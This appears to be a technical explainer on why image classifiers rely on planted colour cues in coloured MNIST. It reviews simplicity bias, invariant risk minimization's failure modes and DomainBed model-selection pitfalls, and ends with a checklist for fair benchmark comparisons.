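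A builder can look for the same excess reliance on colour in two-colour MNIST by lowering the label noise below 15%, so that shape predicts the label better than colour does. If a network still follows colour at 5% noise, where shape is right 95% of the time and colour 85%, it is using the easier cue even though shape would be ten points more accurate.

### Equal cues in training, conflicting cues at test

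A more direct test makes every cue a perfect predictor in training and sets the cues against each other afterwards. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this with four cues. They started from dSprites, a computer-generated collection of simple shapes on a black background, and added colour, which gave about 2.9 million images. For training they selected only images in which colour, shape, size and orientation varied together, so nothing in the data indicated which cue defined the class. For instance, every image of class 1 might show a small red ellipse at one range of angles, and every image of class 2 a larger green square at another.

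The test images cover all 81 combinations of three colours, three shapes, three sizes and three orientations. Scimeca and colleagues score the same answers four times, each time treating a different cue as the correct label. A network that follows only colour scores 100% by colour and 33.3% by each other cue, because any other cue agrees with colour in a third of the combinations. If a network follows a cue on a random share q of the images and other cues on the rest, its accuracy by that cue with L classes is

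accuracy = q + (1 − q)/L

An accuracy of 40% by shape would therefore mean that shape decided only about 10% of the answers.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network, each from ten random starting points: a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns to combine information from them. All three scored near 100% when judged by colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% when judged by any other cue, so they used colour almost exclusively. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the cues, size took its place.

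The test ranks only the cues the builder has labelled. Scimeca and colleagues repeated it with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the class. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but none of the three cues fully explained their answers. The researchers suspect that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue. In coloured digits, stroke thickness could be such a cue.

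The equivalent test on MNIST uses ten-colour MNIST with no bias-conflicting images in training. Darlow and colleagues trained networks on such data, and these scored 0.00% on conflicting images with coloured backgrounds, which agrees with the result on dSprites. The two cues are not quite equal, because some handwritten digits are hard to read while the colours are never ambiguous. Before running the test, the builder should check that each cue alone is enough for nearly perfect accuracy, by training one network on grayscale digits and another on plain patches of colour.

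### An explanation from the space of weights

Many settings of a network's weights fit the ambiguous training data perfectly. When colour and shape conflict in an image, some of these settings make the network follow colour and others make it follow shape. Scimeca and colleagues argue that the settings that follow colour take up far more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

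To test this, they first trained networks to follow the other cues, using all combinations of the cues and labels based on, say, orientation. They then shifted each network's weights in a random direction and trained it again for 50 passes through the data. Networks that had followed colour still did so after large shifts, while those that had followed another cue increasingly turned to colour as the shift grew. Scimeca and colleagues also traced a path through the weight space from a network that followed colour to one that followed orientation, keeping the error on the ambiguous data close to zero. The network followed colour along most of the path and switched only near the end.

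Their explanation for the difference is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when several would fit the data. The theory they use measures the complexity K of a function f by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If someone draws the weights at random, the probability of getting f is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Each additional unit of complexity therefore lowers the limit by the same factor. Since nobody can compute K exactly, Scimeca and colleagues counted the parameters in the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with a training error below 1%.

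| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank by use in the ResNet | Rank by resistance to shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Shape needs about 15 times as many parameters as colour. The ranking by parameters matches the ranking by use, but the experiment with shifted weights swaps size and shape in the order. Four cues from one dataset are limited evidence for a general explanation. The formula gives only an upper limit for randomly drawn weights, whereas training changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. The parameter counts measure what is simple for a ResNet, which may differ for other types of network, although colour came first in all three.

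### Predictive power and availability

An earlier study suggests that some of the preference for colour exists before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours and passed the images through networks with random weights. They trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the networks' upper layers. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same after the networks were trained on data in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. When shape and colour both predicted the label, shape was sometimes harder to read after training than before.

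Reading features from a network shows what information it contains, but not what determines its answers. The networks of Ramé and colleagues, for example, had learned the shapes but still followed colour. Reading features from an untrained network is still a quick first check on a new dataset. If colour is much easier to read than shape, a network trained on that dataset will probably rely on colour.

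In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how predictive a cue is from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with a core cue that matched the label 90% of the time and a second cue whose predictive power and availability they could vary. They made the second cue more available by multiplying its signal by a larger number, which adds no information about the label. They then compared the trained network with the best possible classifier, since some use of a correlated cue is correct. Their bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the network relies on the second cue exactly as much as the best classifier does.

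When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on that cue even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the second cue was 64 times as strong as the core cue but matched the label only 85% of the time. The bias increased with the number of layers. Networks without a nonlinear step between layers showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer with such a step was enough to produce a clear bias.

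In image experiments, Hermann and colleagues used size to make a cue more available. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. An 18-layer ResNet relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. Since both cues were colours, a difference between colour and shape cannot explain the effect of size.

### What the tangent kernel adds

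Why an easy cue should dominate is clearest from how one training example affects the others. When a training step changes the weights to correct the output for one red digit, the outputs for other images change too. The neural tangent kernel measures how closely two images are connected in this way:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for image x changes with each weight. If the kernel values between red digits are high, a training step on one red digit also changes the outputs for other red digits.

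The kernel values for all pairs of training images form a large table. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the images, such as "positive for red, negative for green", and each pattern has an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training. With a squared-error loss, a learning rate η and training time t, the share of a pattern that the network has still to learn is then

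e^(−ηλt)

If colour has an eigenvalue of 10 and shape an eigenvalue of 1, the network has learned only 37% of the shape pattern by the time it has learned 99% of the colour pattern.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) connects these eigenvalues to spurious cues. Lim, Kim and Moon study a linear network trained on clustered data, where most images are in clusters whose cue agrees with the label. They prove that features corresponding to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the clusters' centres are about equally far from the origin. The network therefore learns the spurious cue sooner.

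Learning colour first would not matter much if the network learned shape equally well later. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculate how much weight each feature has at the end of training. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight for cluster k is

w_k = π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the images, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 95% and 5% of the images, and set both distances to 1. With v = 0.001, the weights are about 1.00 and 0.98. With v = 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of ten to one. Variation among the images of a cluster thus makes the imbalance in the training data persist after training.

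This result need not contradict Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no bias towards the more available cue. Their proof assumes that the variation within each class is small, and it concerns the strength of a cue's signal, not the number of images that contain it. For two-layer networks with a common nonlinear step, they do find a bias, and for equally predictive cues it always favours the more available one. However, the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the paper's sensitivity measure, so the theorem is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

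Lim and colleagues also address the theory that networks rely on spurious cues because the usual loss function favours the widest possible margin between classes. They add a penalty that counteracts this preference. As the penalty becomes very strong, the balance between features approaches that of a linear network trained with squared error. That balance still favours the large clusters, so the preference for wide margins cannot be the only cause.

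To test whether the theory extends to nonlinear networks, they trained a two-layer network on coloured MNIST digits in two classes, with a 95% link between colour and label. According to the kernel, the colour labels were easier to learn than the true ones. Early in training, the network's answers on test images did match colour more often than the true label, but this later reversed. Its final accuracy on randomly coloured digits was about 92%, compared with more than 98% for training on the original MNIST. If colour caused the whole difference, it decided about one answer in eight:

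(0.98 − 0.92) / (0.98 − 0.50) ≈ 0.13

The kernel correctly indicated which cue the network would learn first, but it did not show that the network would end up relying mainly on shape.

### The size of the coloured area

Joshi and colleagues showed with their patches that shrinking the coloured area can be enough to make a network learn shape. Lim and colleagues measured the corresponding change in the kernel. They put a white patch in the corner of MNIST digits, mostly those of one class, and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, or from 0.1% to 6% of the image. The larger the patch, the more available the cue was by their measure.

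Reducing the coloured area does not always help. In *Causal Feature Alignment*, Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish ones from fives on red and green backgrounds. It scored 99.9% on test images that kept the link between colour and digit, but only 59.1% when they broke it. If they broke it by assigning colours at random, colour decided about 82% of the answers, even though a 1 and a 5 look very different. Cropping the images to a box around the digit and enlarging them, or blanking out the background, raised the lower score only to about 63%.

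This is probably because a rough box still contains coloured background around the strokes, and enlarging the crop makes that area bigger again. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the coloured patch became smaller. To weaken the cue, a builder should therefore reduce the number of coloured pixels in the final image and count them after any cropping or resizing.

### Architecture and learning rate

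In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared three types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two colour-image datasets. The cue was a white 4 × 4 pixel patch whose position indicated the class. All the networks scored almost perfectly with the patch and much worse without it. The drop was largest for vision transformers, smaller for fully connected networks and smallest for convolutional networks.

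This ranking may not apply to colour. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which makes the position of a patch relatively hard to use, but colour is available to its first filters. In Scimeca and colleagues' test, which included colour as a cue, the convolutional network also relied heavily on colour, though somewhat less exclusively than the other two networks.

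The ranking can also depend on the learning rate, the size of each step in training. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained five networks at different learning rates on ten-colour MNIST with 2.5% bias-conflicting images. Accuracy on test images without the colour link generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each network.

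| Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% | 3.4 points |
| Plain convolutional | 88.2% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 68.3% | 91.5% | 23.2 points |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 55.7% | 86.4% | 30.7 points |
| Wide ResNet, 101 layers | 61.6% | 85.3% | 23.6 points |

The 50-layer ResNet does much worse than the fully connected network at its lowest accuracy and much better at its highest. The 31-point difference between its lowest and highest accuracy is about as large as the gain that Lee and colleagues measured when the share of conflicting images rose from 1% to 5%. The networks were not all tested over the same range of learning rates. The plain convolutional network's range started ten times higher than most, which may partly explain why its accuracy varied so little. For the 18-layer ResNet, changing the batch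 size or the momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, also moved accuracy by more than 20 points. A claim that one architecture relies on colour more than another therefore means little without the training settings.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the conflicting images. Early in training, the network follows colour and misclassifies these images. A high learning rate quickly makes the network's outputs larger, and so its wrong answers more confident. The usual loss function penalizes confident errors heavily. In a simplified case with two classes, let m be the size of the difference between the outputs for the two classes. The loss is then log(1 + e^m) for a wrong answer and log(1 + e^(−m)) for a right one. If 2.5% of the images are conflicting, they account for about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and 95% at m = 5. Training then mainly corrects the errors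 that colour causes. In the experiments, test accuracy was higher for networks in which conflicting images had at some point accounted for a larger share of the loss. This fits the explanation but does not prove it.

In Suhail and Sethi's experiments, by contrast, a higher learning rate increased reliance on the patch. The results may both be right, because the position of Suhail and Sethi's patch always matched the class in training, so there were no conflicting images to produce large errors. The two studies also use different cues, and Suhail and Sethi remove theirs at test time instead of breaking its link to the label. An experiment on ten-colour MNIST with and without conflicting images, at the same learning rates, would show whether those images account for the difference.

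### Random seeds

The random seed sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training images. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of the cues stayed much the same across ten initializations. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that easy features led to more similar internal representations across runs than hard ones did.

The random seed matters more when neither cue has a clear advantage, as in the unstable results of Bahng and colleagues at 0.3% conflicting images. A single run can establish that colour dominates when colour and label are perfectly linked. Near the point where networks begin to learn shape, the builder should report the spread over many runs, because an average of 50% could come from networks that all score about 50% or from a mix of very high and very low scores.

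### Large pretrained models

Nearly all the evidence on planted colours comes from small networks, most of them trained only on the test's own training images. Pretraining could make a network rely on colour more or less. A network pretrained on millions of photographs can already recognise many shapes, which should make shape easier to use, but it can also recognise colours and backgrounds.

The few relevant results for pretrained networks come from photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. Removing the colour from the background improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. This also happened in networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they too used background colour, although the grayscale background still contained other cues.

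Lim and colleagues used photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. The network was probably an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, as in their other experiments with photographs. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy on balanced test images was as follows:

| | Dark | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 90.6% | 22.6% |
| Dogs | 93.8% | 93.8% |

The network misclassified most light cats as dogs but recognised dark dogs as accurately as light ones. It had apparently learned to answer "cat" only for animals that were both cat-like and dark. Pretraining did not prevent reliance on the cue, but the reliance was one-sided, which the average accuracy of 58% over the two unusual groups does not show.

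An 18-layer ResNet is small by current standards, and none of these studies tests a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. The equal-cue test would need changes for such a model, because it has already learned to recognise digits by shape, and asking it to name a coloured digit would therefore favour shape over colour. The builder could instead invent two class names and show the model a few labelled examples in which colour and shape both match the name. The model's answer for a digit with the shape of one class and the colour of the other would then show which cue it had used. The builder should also swap the names and vary the order of the examples, since either could influence the answer.

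## Comparing training methods on coloured digits

A training method meant to reduce reliance on colour has to beat ordinary training (ERM) on images where the link between colour and label seen in training no longer holds. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a well-documented case, because other groups have repeated, varied and criticised the test that Arjovsky and colleagues ran on two-colour MNIST. IRM's score depends heavily on how researchers choose its settings.

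### The IRMv1 objective

IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. Finding them exactly means solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ( ∂Rₑ(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1 )² ]

where the sum runs over the training environments e.

- Φ is the whole network. For each image it gives one number, whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the confidence.
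- Rₑ(Φ) is the average loss in environment e. If λ is 0, only these losses remain and IRMv1 is the same as ERM.
- w is a single number that multiplies every output. It stays fixed at 1.
- The derivative measures how fast the loss in e would change if all outputs grew or shrank by the same factor. It is zero when the network's confidence already has the best scale for that environment.
- λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much a wrong scale costs compared with a wrong prediction.

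A small calculation shows why this works against colour. Suppose that label, shape and colour each take the values +1 and −1, and that the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. For a network that outputs c times the colour, the derivative is

c² − c · b

where b is 1 minus twice the colour's flip probability. In two-colour MNIST, b is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so no single c (except zero) makes both derivatives vanish. The compromise c = 0.7 leaves derivatives of −0.07 and +0.07, whose squares add up to 0.0098. A network that outputs 0.5 times the shape has a derivative of zero in both environments, because the label noise is the same in both.

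The colour rule has a total loss of 0.51 and the shape rule 0.75. The colour rule therefore has the lower objective until λ reaches about 24, after which the shape rule does. A real network can mix the two cues, so its switch will happen at a different λ.

A more obvious penalty would be the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on a linear example and found that the penalty jumps where it should fall smoothly to zero, because the best classifier gives the unstable cue an ever larger weight as the features contain less of it. The derivative avoids this problem, but it also gives no penalty to a network that outputs zero for every image. Only the loss terms count against such a network, so training with a very large λ can produce a network that only guesses.

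IRM's theoretical guarantee covers only linear problems and requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r the number of independent features that the network keeps. Two-colour MNIST has 392 inputs, so keeping a single feature would require more than 783 environments. The experiment has two, so the evidence for IRM on coloured digits comes from the measured scores.

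Over ten runs, IRM averaged 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, where ERM had 17.1% and the grayscale network 73.0%. If the training accuracy stands in for accuracy on new images with the same colour link, the formula for how often a network follows colour gives

q = (0.708 − 0.669) / 0.75 ≈ 0.05

By this estimate, the network followed colour on about one image in twenty, and misread shapes account for more than half of the gap between its score and the 75% ceiling. Its test score varied more between runs than the grayscale network's, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points compared with 0.4.

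### Changing the environments

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied one part of the setup at a time. They trained for 500 steps and raised λ from 1 to 10,000 after the first 100.

They first varied the difference in colour-flip probability between the two training environments, keeping the average at 20%. IRMv1 beat ERM at every nonzero difference. Its test accuracy passed 50% once the difference reached 5 percentage points, and came close to a grayscale network's 70.6% at larger differences.

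In the next experiment, the label noise also differed between the environments, so shape was no longer perfectly stable either. With a difference of 5 points, IRMv1 still scored 70.4%. At 10 points, the same as the difference for colour, its score fell to about 50%, and with larger differences it moved towards ERM's score. IRMv1 therefore gives more weight to whichever cue has the steadier link to the label, not to shape in particular, so the builder has to make sure that shape is the steadier cue.

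Choe and colleagues also changed the number of classes, the strength of the colour link and the label noise:

| Version | ERM | IRMv1 | Grayscale network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, original recipe | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Two classes, colour matches 55% and 65% of training labels | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Two classes, no label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

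IRMv1's lead over ERM shrinks from 48 points with two classes to 19 with ten. Choe and colleagues suspect the penalty works less well when it sums squared derivatives over many outputs. A method's result on two-colour MNIST is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on ten-colour MNIST.

Without label noise, IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, even after 10,000 training steps. A likely reason is that, without noise, a network can fit nearly every training image with high confidence. Both the loss and the penalty are then close to zero whether the network uses shape or colour, so the penalty no longer distinguishes between the two.

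Adding environments did not help. With colour-flip probabilities spread between 10% and 30%, IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three and 68.4% with ten. Performance on this task depends on the distance between the most different environments, and two environments are enough to cover that distance.

### The problem reduced to two bits

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replaced each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. This let them solve each objective exactly instead of relying on how a network happened to train. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ differs from Y with probability α, and the colour bit X₂ differs from Y with probability β, which varies between environments.

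With the original values, α = 0.25 and β = 0.1 and 0.2, IRMv1 with a very large λ gives the shape rule, which outputs 0.5 · X₁ and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The ERM solution has a loss of 0.985 when the colours are reversed, about twice that of a network that always outputs zero.

Kamath and colleagues then lowered the label noise to α = 0.1 and set β to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments. Shape now predicts the label better than colour in both, which should make the task easier. The table gives the losses and the outputs for an image with X₁ = +1 (the signs of the outputs are reversed for X₁ = −1).

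| Solution | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if it disagrees | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, reversed colours (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss on reversed colours. Raising λ increases both the reliance on colour and this loss, moving the solution steadily from the values in the ERM row to those in the IRMv1 row.

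Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short derivation of this result. Write the output as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The penalty in an environment is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2 · w₁w₂ · a · b = w₁ · a + w₂ · b

Only b differs between the two environments, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

2 · w₁w₂ · a = w₂

One way to satisfy this is w₂ = 0, which gives the shape rule or the zero output. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a), and putting that back into the first equation gives

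w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²)

For α = 0.1, this means w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ ≈ ±0.33. The positive value of w₂ gives the outputs 0.96 and 0.29 in the table.

The solution does not depend on b, so this mixed rule has zero penalty in every environment, including the one with reversed colours. Adding training environments therefore cannot help detect it. IRMv1 selects the zero-penalty rule with the lowest training loss, which is the mixed rule when β is below about 0.28.

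The penalty does not detect the problem because it uses only the derivative with respect to one overall scale. At β = 0.2, the average label of images with X₁ = +1 is 0.95 when the colour agrees and 0.38 when it does not. The mixed rule's prediction is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel in the derivative.

The extra solutions exist only if the label noise is below 14.6% with the squared loss, or below 7.7% with the logistic loss that classifiers normally use. The original 25% is above both limits, but someone building a benchmark may want to lower the noise so that shape predicts the label better than colour does. With the squared loss and the original colour flips of 10% and 20%, the mixed rule has the lower training loss at any noise level between about 5% and 14.6%, according to the equations. Kamath and colleagues found the same failure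 with the logistic loss at 5% noise.

Accuracy would not reveal this failure in the two-bit problem. Apart from the zero output, the three rules in the table all give outputs with the same sign as the shape bit, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment and they differ only in confidence. In a real network, a misleading colour could well change the prediction for a hard-to-read digit, but the loss on reversed colours is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

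### The same failure in trained networks

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on the coloured digits themselves, 100 times for each method, with random settings and the squared loss. On the original recipe, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. When they changed the flip probabilities to those of the two-bit failure, the two methods did about equally well, although the exact solution would suggest that IRMv1 should do worse.

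Part of the difference comes from the architecture. In the usual fully connected network, shape and colour enter through the same pixels. When Kamath and colleagues gave each cue its own branch, a design closer to the two-bit problem, the weakness of IRMv1 became more visible. The weakness was generally less visible with the logistic loss. A comparison with only one network and one loss may therefore miss or exaggerate a failure.

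Limited data cause a different problem. In a two-bit problem with three environments and 25% label noise, the strict form of IRMv1, which allows no penalty, finds the shape rule. Kamath and colleagues then shifted the flip probabilities by half a percentage point or less to imitate random sampling. After the shifts, no useful rule satisfied the strict condition, and the solution was to output zero for every image. The shifts made little difference with a moderate λ, but above a certain λ the solution dropped abruptly to zero.

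Shifts of this size are realistic, because with 25,000 images per environment the share of noisy labels has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The weight λ must therefore be large enough to discourage reliance on colour but small enough not to penalise sampling error too heavily. The training loss does not show which values meet both conditions.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski raised another objection in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). Kamath and colleagues summarize the paper as constructing a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRMv1 objective and nearly matches true IRM on the training environments, but does no better than ERM on environments far from those. The construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that a network can in effect memorize which environment an image comes from. In two-colour MNIST, every combination of shape,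 colour and label occurs in both environments, so this objection applies more to natural data than to the digits.

Even exact IRM can produce a poor predictor when two cues are both stable. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, one of the two cues is informative more often in the training environments than elsewhere. IRM yields a predictor that uses this cue because its training loss is lower, but in the worst new environment the resulting predictor is no better than always outputting zero. This could matter for digits if, for example, stroke thickness had a stable link to the label.

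### Which data chose the published settings

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released keeps the penalty weight at 1 until step 190 of 501 and then raises it to about 91,257. Nobody would arrive at such numbers by theory. They come from a random search, whose ranges Kamath and colleagues list:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | 64 to 511 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
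| Weight of the penalty on large network weights | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Step at which λ rises from 1 | 50 to 250 |
| λ after that step | 100 to 1,000,000 |

According to Kamath and colleagues, the search kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the two training environments and the test environment. The reversed colours in the test environment therefore influenced the choice, and probably decided it, because a network that relies on colour has its lowest accuracy there. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily.

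The 66.9% therefore shows that some IRMv1 settings lead a network to ignore most of the colour, but not that someone without access to the test colours would find those settings. The comparison with ERM's 17.1% is also uneven, because ERM did not get the same hyperparameter search.

### The DomainBed results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, gave both methods the same treatment. Both had also worked on the original IRM paper. Their software, DomainBed, runs 14 training methods on seven datasets, one of which is two-colour MNIST. For each method they drew 20 random settings, and they compared three rules for model selection:

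- **Training-environment selection** keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out selection** trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It keeps the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training environments.
- **Test-environment selection** uses images with the test colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark. They limit it to one check per setting, at the end of training.

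Accuracy on reversed colours was as follows, with the standard error over three repetitions of the whole study:

| Model selection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 10.0 ± 0.1% | 10.2 ± 0.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 23.1 ± 10.7% |
| Test environment | 28.7 ± 0.5% | 58.5 ± 3.3% |

Changing the selection rule changes IRM's score by 48 points. Under the first rule, all 14 methods score between 9.8% and 10.5%, so we can learn almost nothing about the methods from these scores. If the search produces both a network that follows colour (85% accuracy on training colours) and one that follows shape (75%), a rule that selects for the highest accuracy on training colours will always keep the network that follows colour.

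Leave-one-out selection fails for a related reason. With only two training environments, holding one out leaves IRM a single environment to train on, so it has nothing to compare. Colour also predicts the label well in the held-out environment, so selection again favours models that rely on colour. IRM's score of 23.1% probably doesn't show partial success either. Two runs near 10% and one near 50%, the score for guessing, would give a mean of 23.1 with a standard error of 10.7.

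The last row is the fairest available test of IRM because both methods had the same access to the test colours. IRM leads by 30 points, about nine times the standard error of the difference, so its advantage on this task is real, though smaller than the 50 points in the original comparison. ERM gains almost 19 points from this kind of selection alone.

The gap between 58.5% and the original 66.9% has several possible causes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a convolutional network and full-size digits, and checked only the final network for each setting. They also drew λ from a range of 0.1 to 100,000, so about half of their draws fell below 100, the lowest value in the original search. With only 20 draws, few would have been as large as the published λ.

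### Why the DomainBed average misleads

Papers that use DomainBed often quote a single number for Colored MNIST. This number is an average over three tests, only one of which is the original problem. In each test, a different environment is the test set and the other two are used for training.

When the reversed environment is one of the two used for training, the links between colour and label largely cancel. If the test environment is the one with a 90% link, colour matches the label in 80% of one training environment and 10% of the other, or 45% overall. ERM then does best by following shape, and scores 71.7%. With the 80% environment as the test set, it scores 72.9%. A method that fails completely on reversed colours can therefore still average more than 50% across the test environments.

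ARM, the method with the highest average under training-environment selection, illustrates the problem. It gives the classifier a summary of the images from the environment it is working on. ARM averages 56.2%, compared with 51.5% for ERM and 52.0% for IRM, but it scores only 10.2% on reversed colours. Its lead comes from the other two tests, mainly the environment with the 90% link, where its 82.0% accuracy exceeds the shape-only ceiling. ARM must have used colour there, probably because its training environments had opposite links and the summary helped it identify which one applied.

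Leave-one-out selection distorts results on the two easier tests in the opposite direction. ERM scores 50.0% and 50.1% on them, more than 20 points below its results under the first rule. A network trained on one environment follows colour, so it is right at most 20% of the time on the other environment when the link between colour and label is reversed there. Settings under which the network learns nothing give 50% accuracy, so the rule probably selected those.

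Such averages can also change between versions of a study. In the first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), MMD, a method that matches feature distributions across environments, had the best leave-one-out average on two-colour MNIST, at 42.6% compared with 34.2% for ERM. In the 2021 version, the two were practically equal, at 36.8% and 36.7%.

### Selecting a model without the test colours

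IRM should not be expected to succeed without any information about the test colours, because the training images alone do not determine which cue will fail. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that every selection rule relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and that nobody can verify it in advance. Training-environment selection is justified only if the two are similar, which is false by design on two-colour MNIST. Researchers must therefore choose which kind of outside information to use, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask that whoever proposes a method also specify how to select its settings.

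The assumption that the useful cue is the stable one can be built into the rule for selecting a model as well as into the training objective. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes a rule that considers the loss on held-out training images and how far the distribution of a network's features differs between environments. In a test with 12 methods from DomainBed and 20 random settings for each, this rule consistently selected better models on two-colour MNIST than choosing the highest validation accuracy did.

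How well such a rule can work depends on which images it compares. Red and green are about equally common in both training environments, so a network that uses only colour has almost the same distribution of features in each. A clear difference appears only when the rule compares images with the same label. A better average over three tests would also not show whether the rule helps when the colours are reversed.

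A second option is to select the settings on another dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a proposal of this kind by Krueger and colleagues and note that it resembles leave-one-out selection. A builder could tune λ on two-colour Fashion-MNIST, using images with reversed colours, and then use the same value on digits without looking at the digit test set. This assumes that a λ chosen on one dataset also works well on the other, which the builder can check by also tuning on digits and testing on Fashion-MNIST.

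The builder can also set aside a few labelled images with the test colours. This is the most direct solution, but small samples give unreliable estimates of accuracy. With 100 images, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a network that is right half the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of test images instead of the number of checks and found the variation unacceptably high.

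### How many runs a comparison needs

Many papers repeat training with different random seeds but keep the same settings. This measures the variation due to the initial weights but not the variation due to the search for settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead repeated the whole procedure three times, each time with new settings, new initial weights and a new data split. They trained 58,000 networks across all datasets.

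Three repetitions are enough to detect a difference of 30 points but not a small one. Under test-environment selection, IRM averaged 67.7 ± 1.2% over the three tests, and VREx, a related method that penalizes differences in loss between environments, averaged 67.0 ± 1.3%. The difference of 0.7 points is less than half its own standard error, so these figures do not support a ranking of the two.

The necessary number of runs follows from the spread. If both methods have the standard deviation of 2.5 points that Arjovsky and colleagues measured for IRM, an experiment needs about

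2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (2.5 / 3)² ≈ 11

runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 1 point it needs about 98. Since many settings compete in a search, the builder should also retrain the winner with new seeds and report those runs, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

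1. Publish the label noise and the colour-flip probability of each environment, as counted in the finished dataset. IRMv1 reacts to differences in both.
2. Tune ERM as carefully as the new method, with the same number of random settings, the same selection rule and the same network.
3. Publish the search ranges, and check that they include values at which each method is known to work.
4. State which images decided the settings and the final training step. If they had the test colours, say so next to the score and limit the number of checks.
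5. Compute the final score on images that played no part in the selection.
6. Give the accuracy on reversed colours separately from any average, together with the accuracy on new images with the training link.
7. Train a grayscale network under the same conditions.
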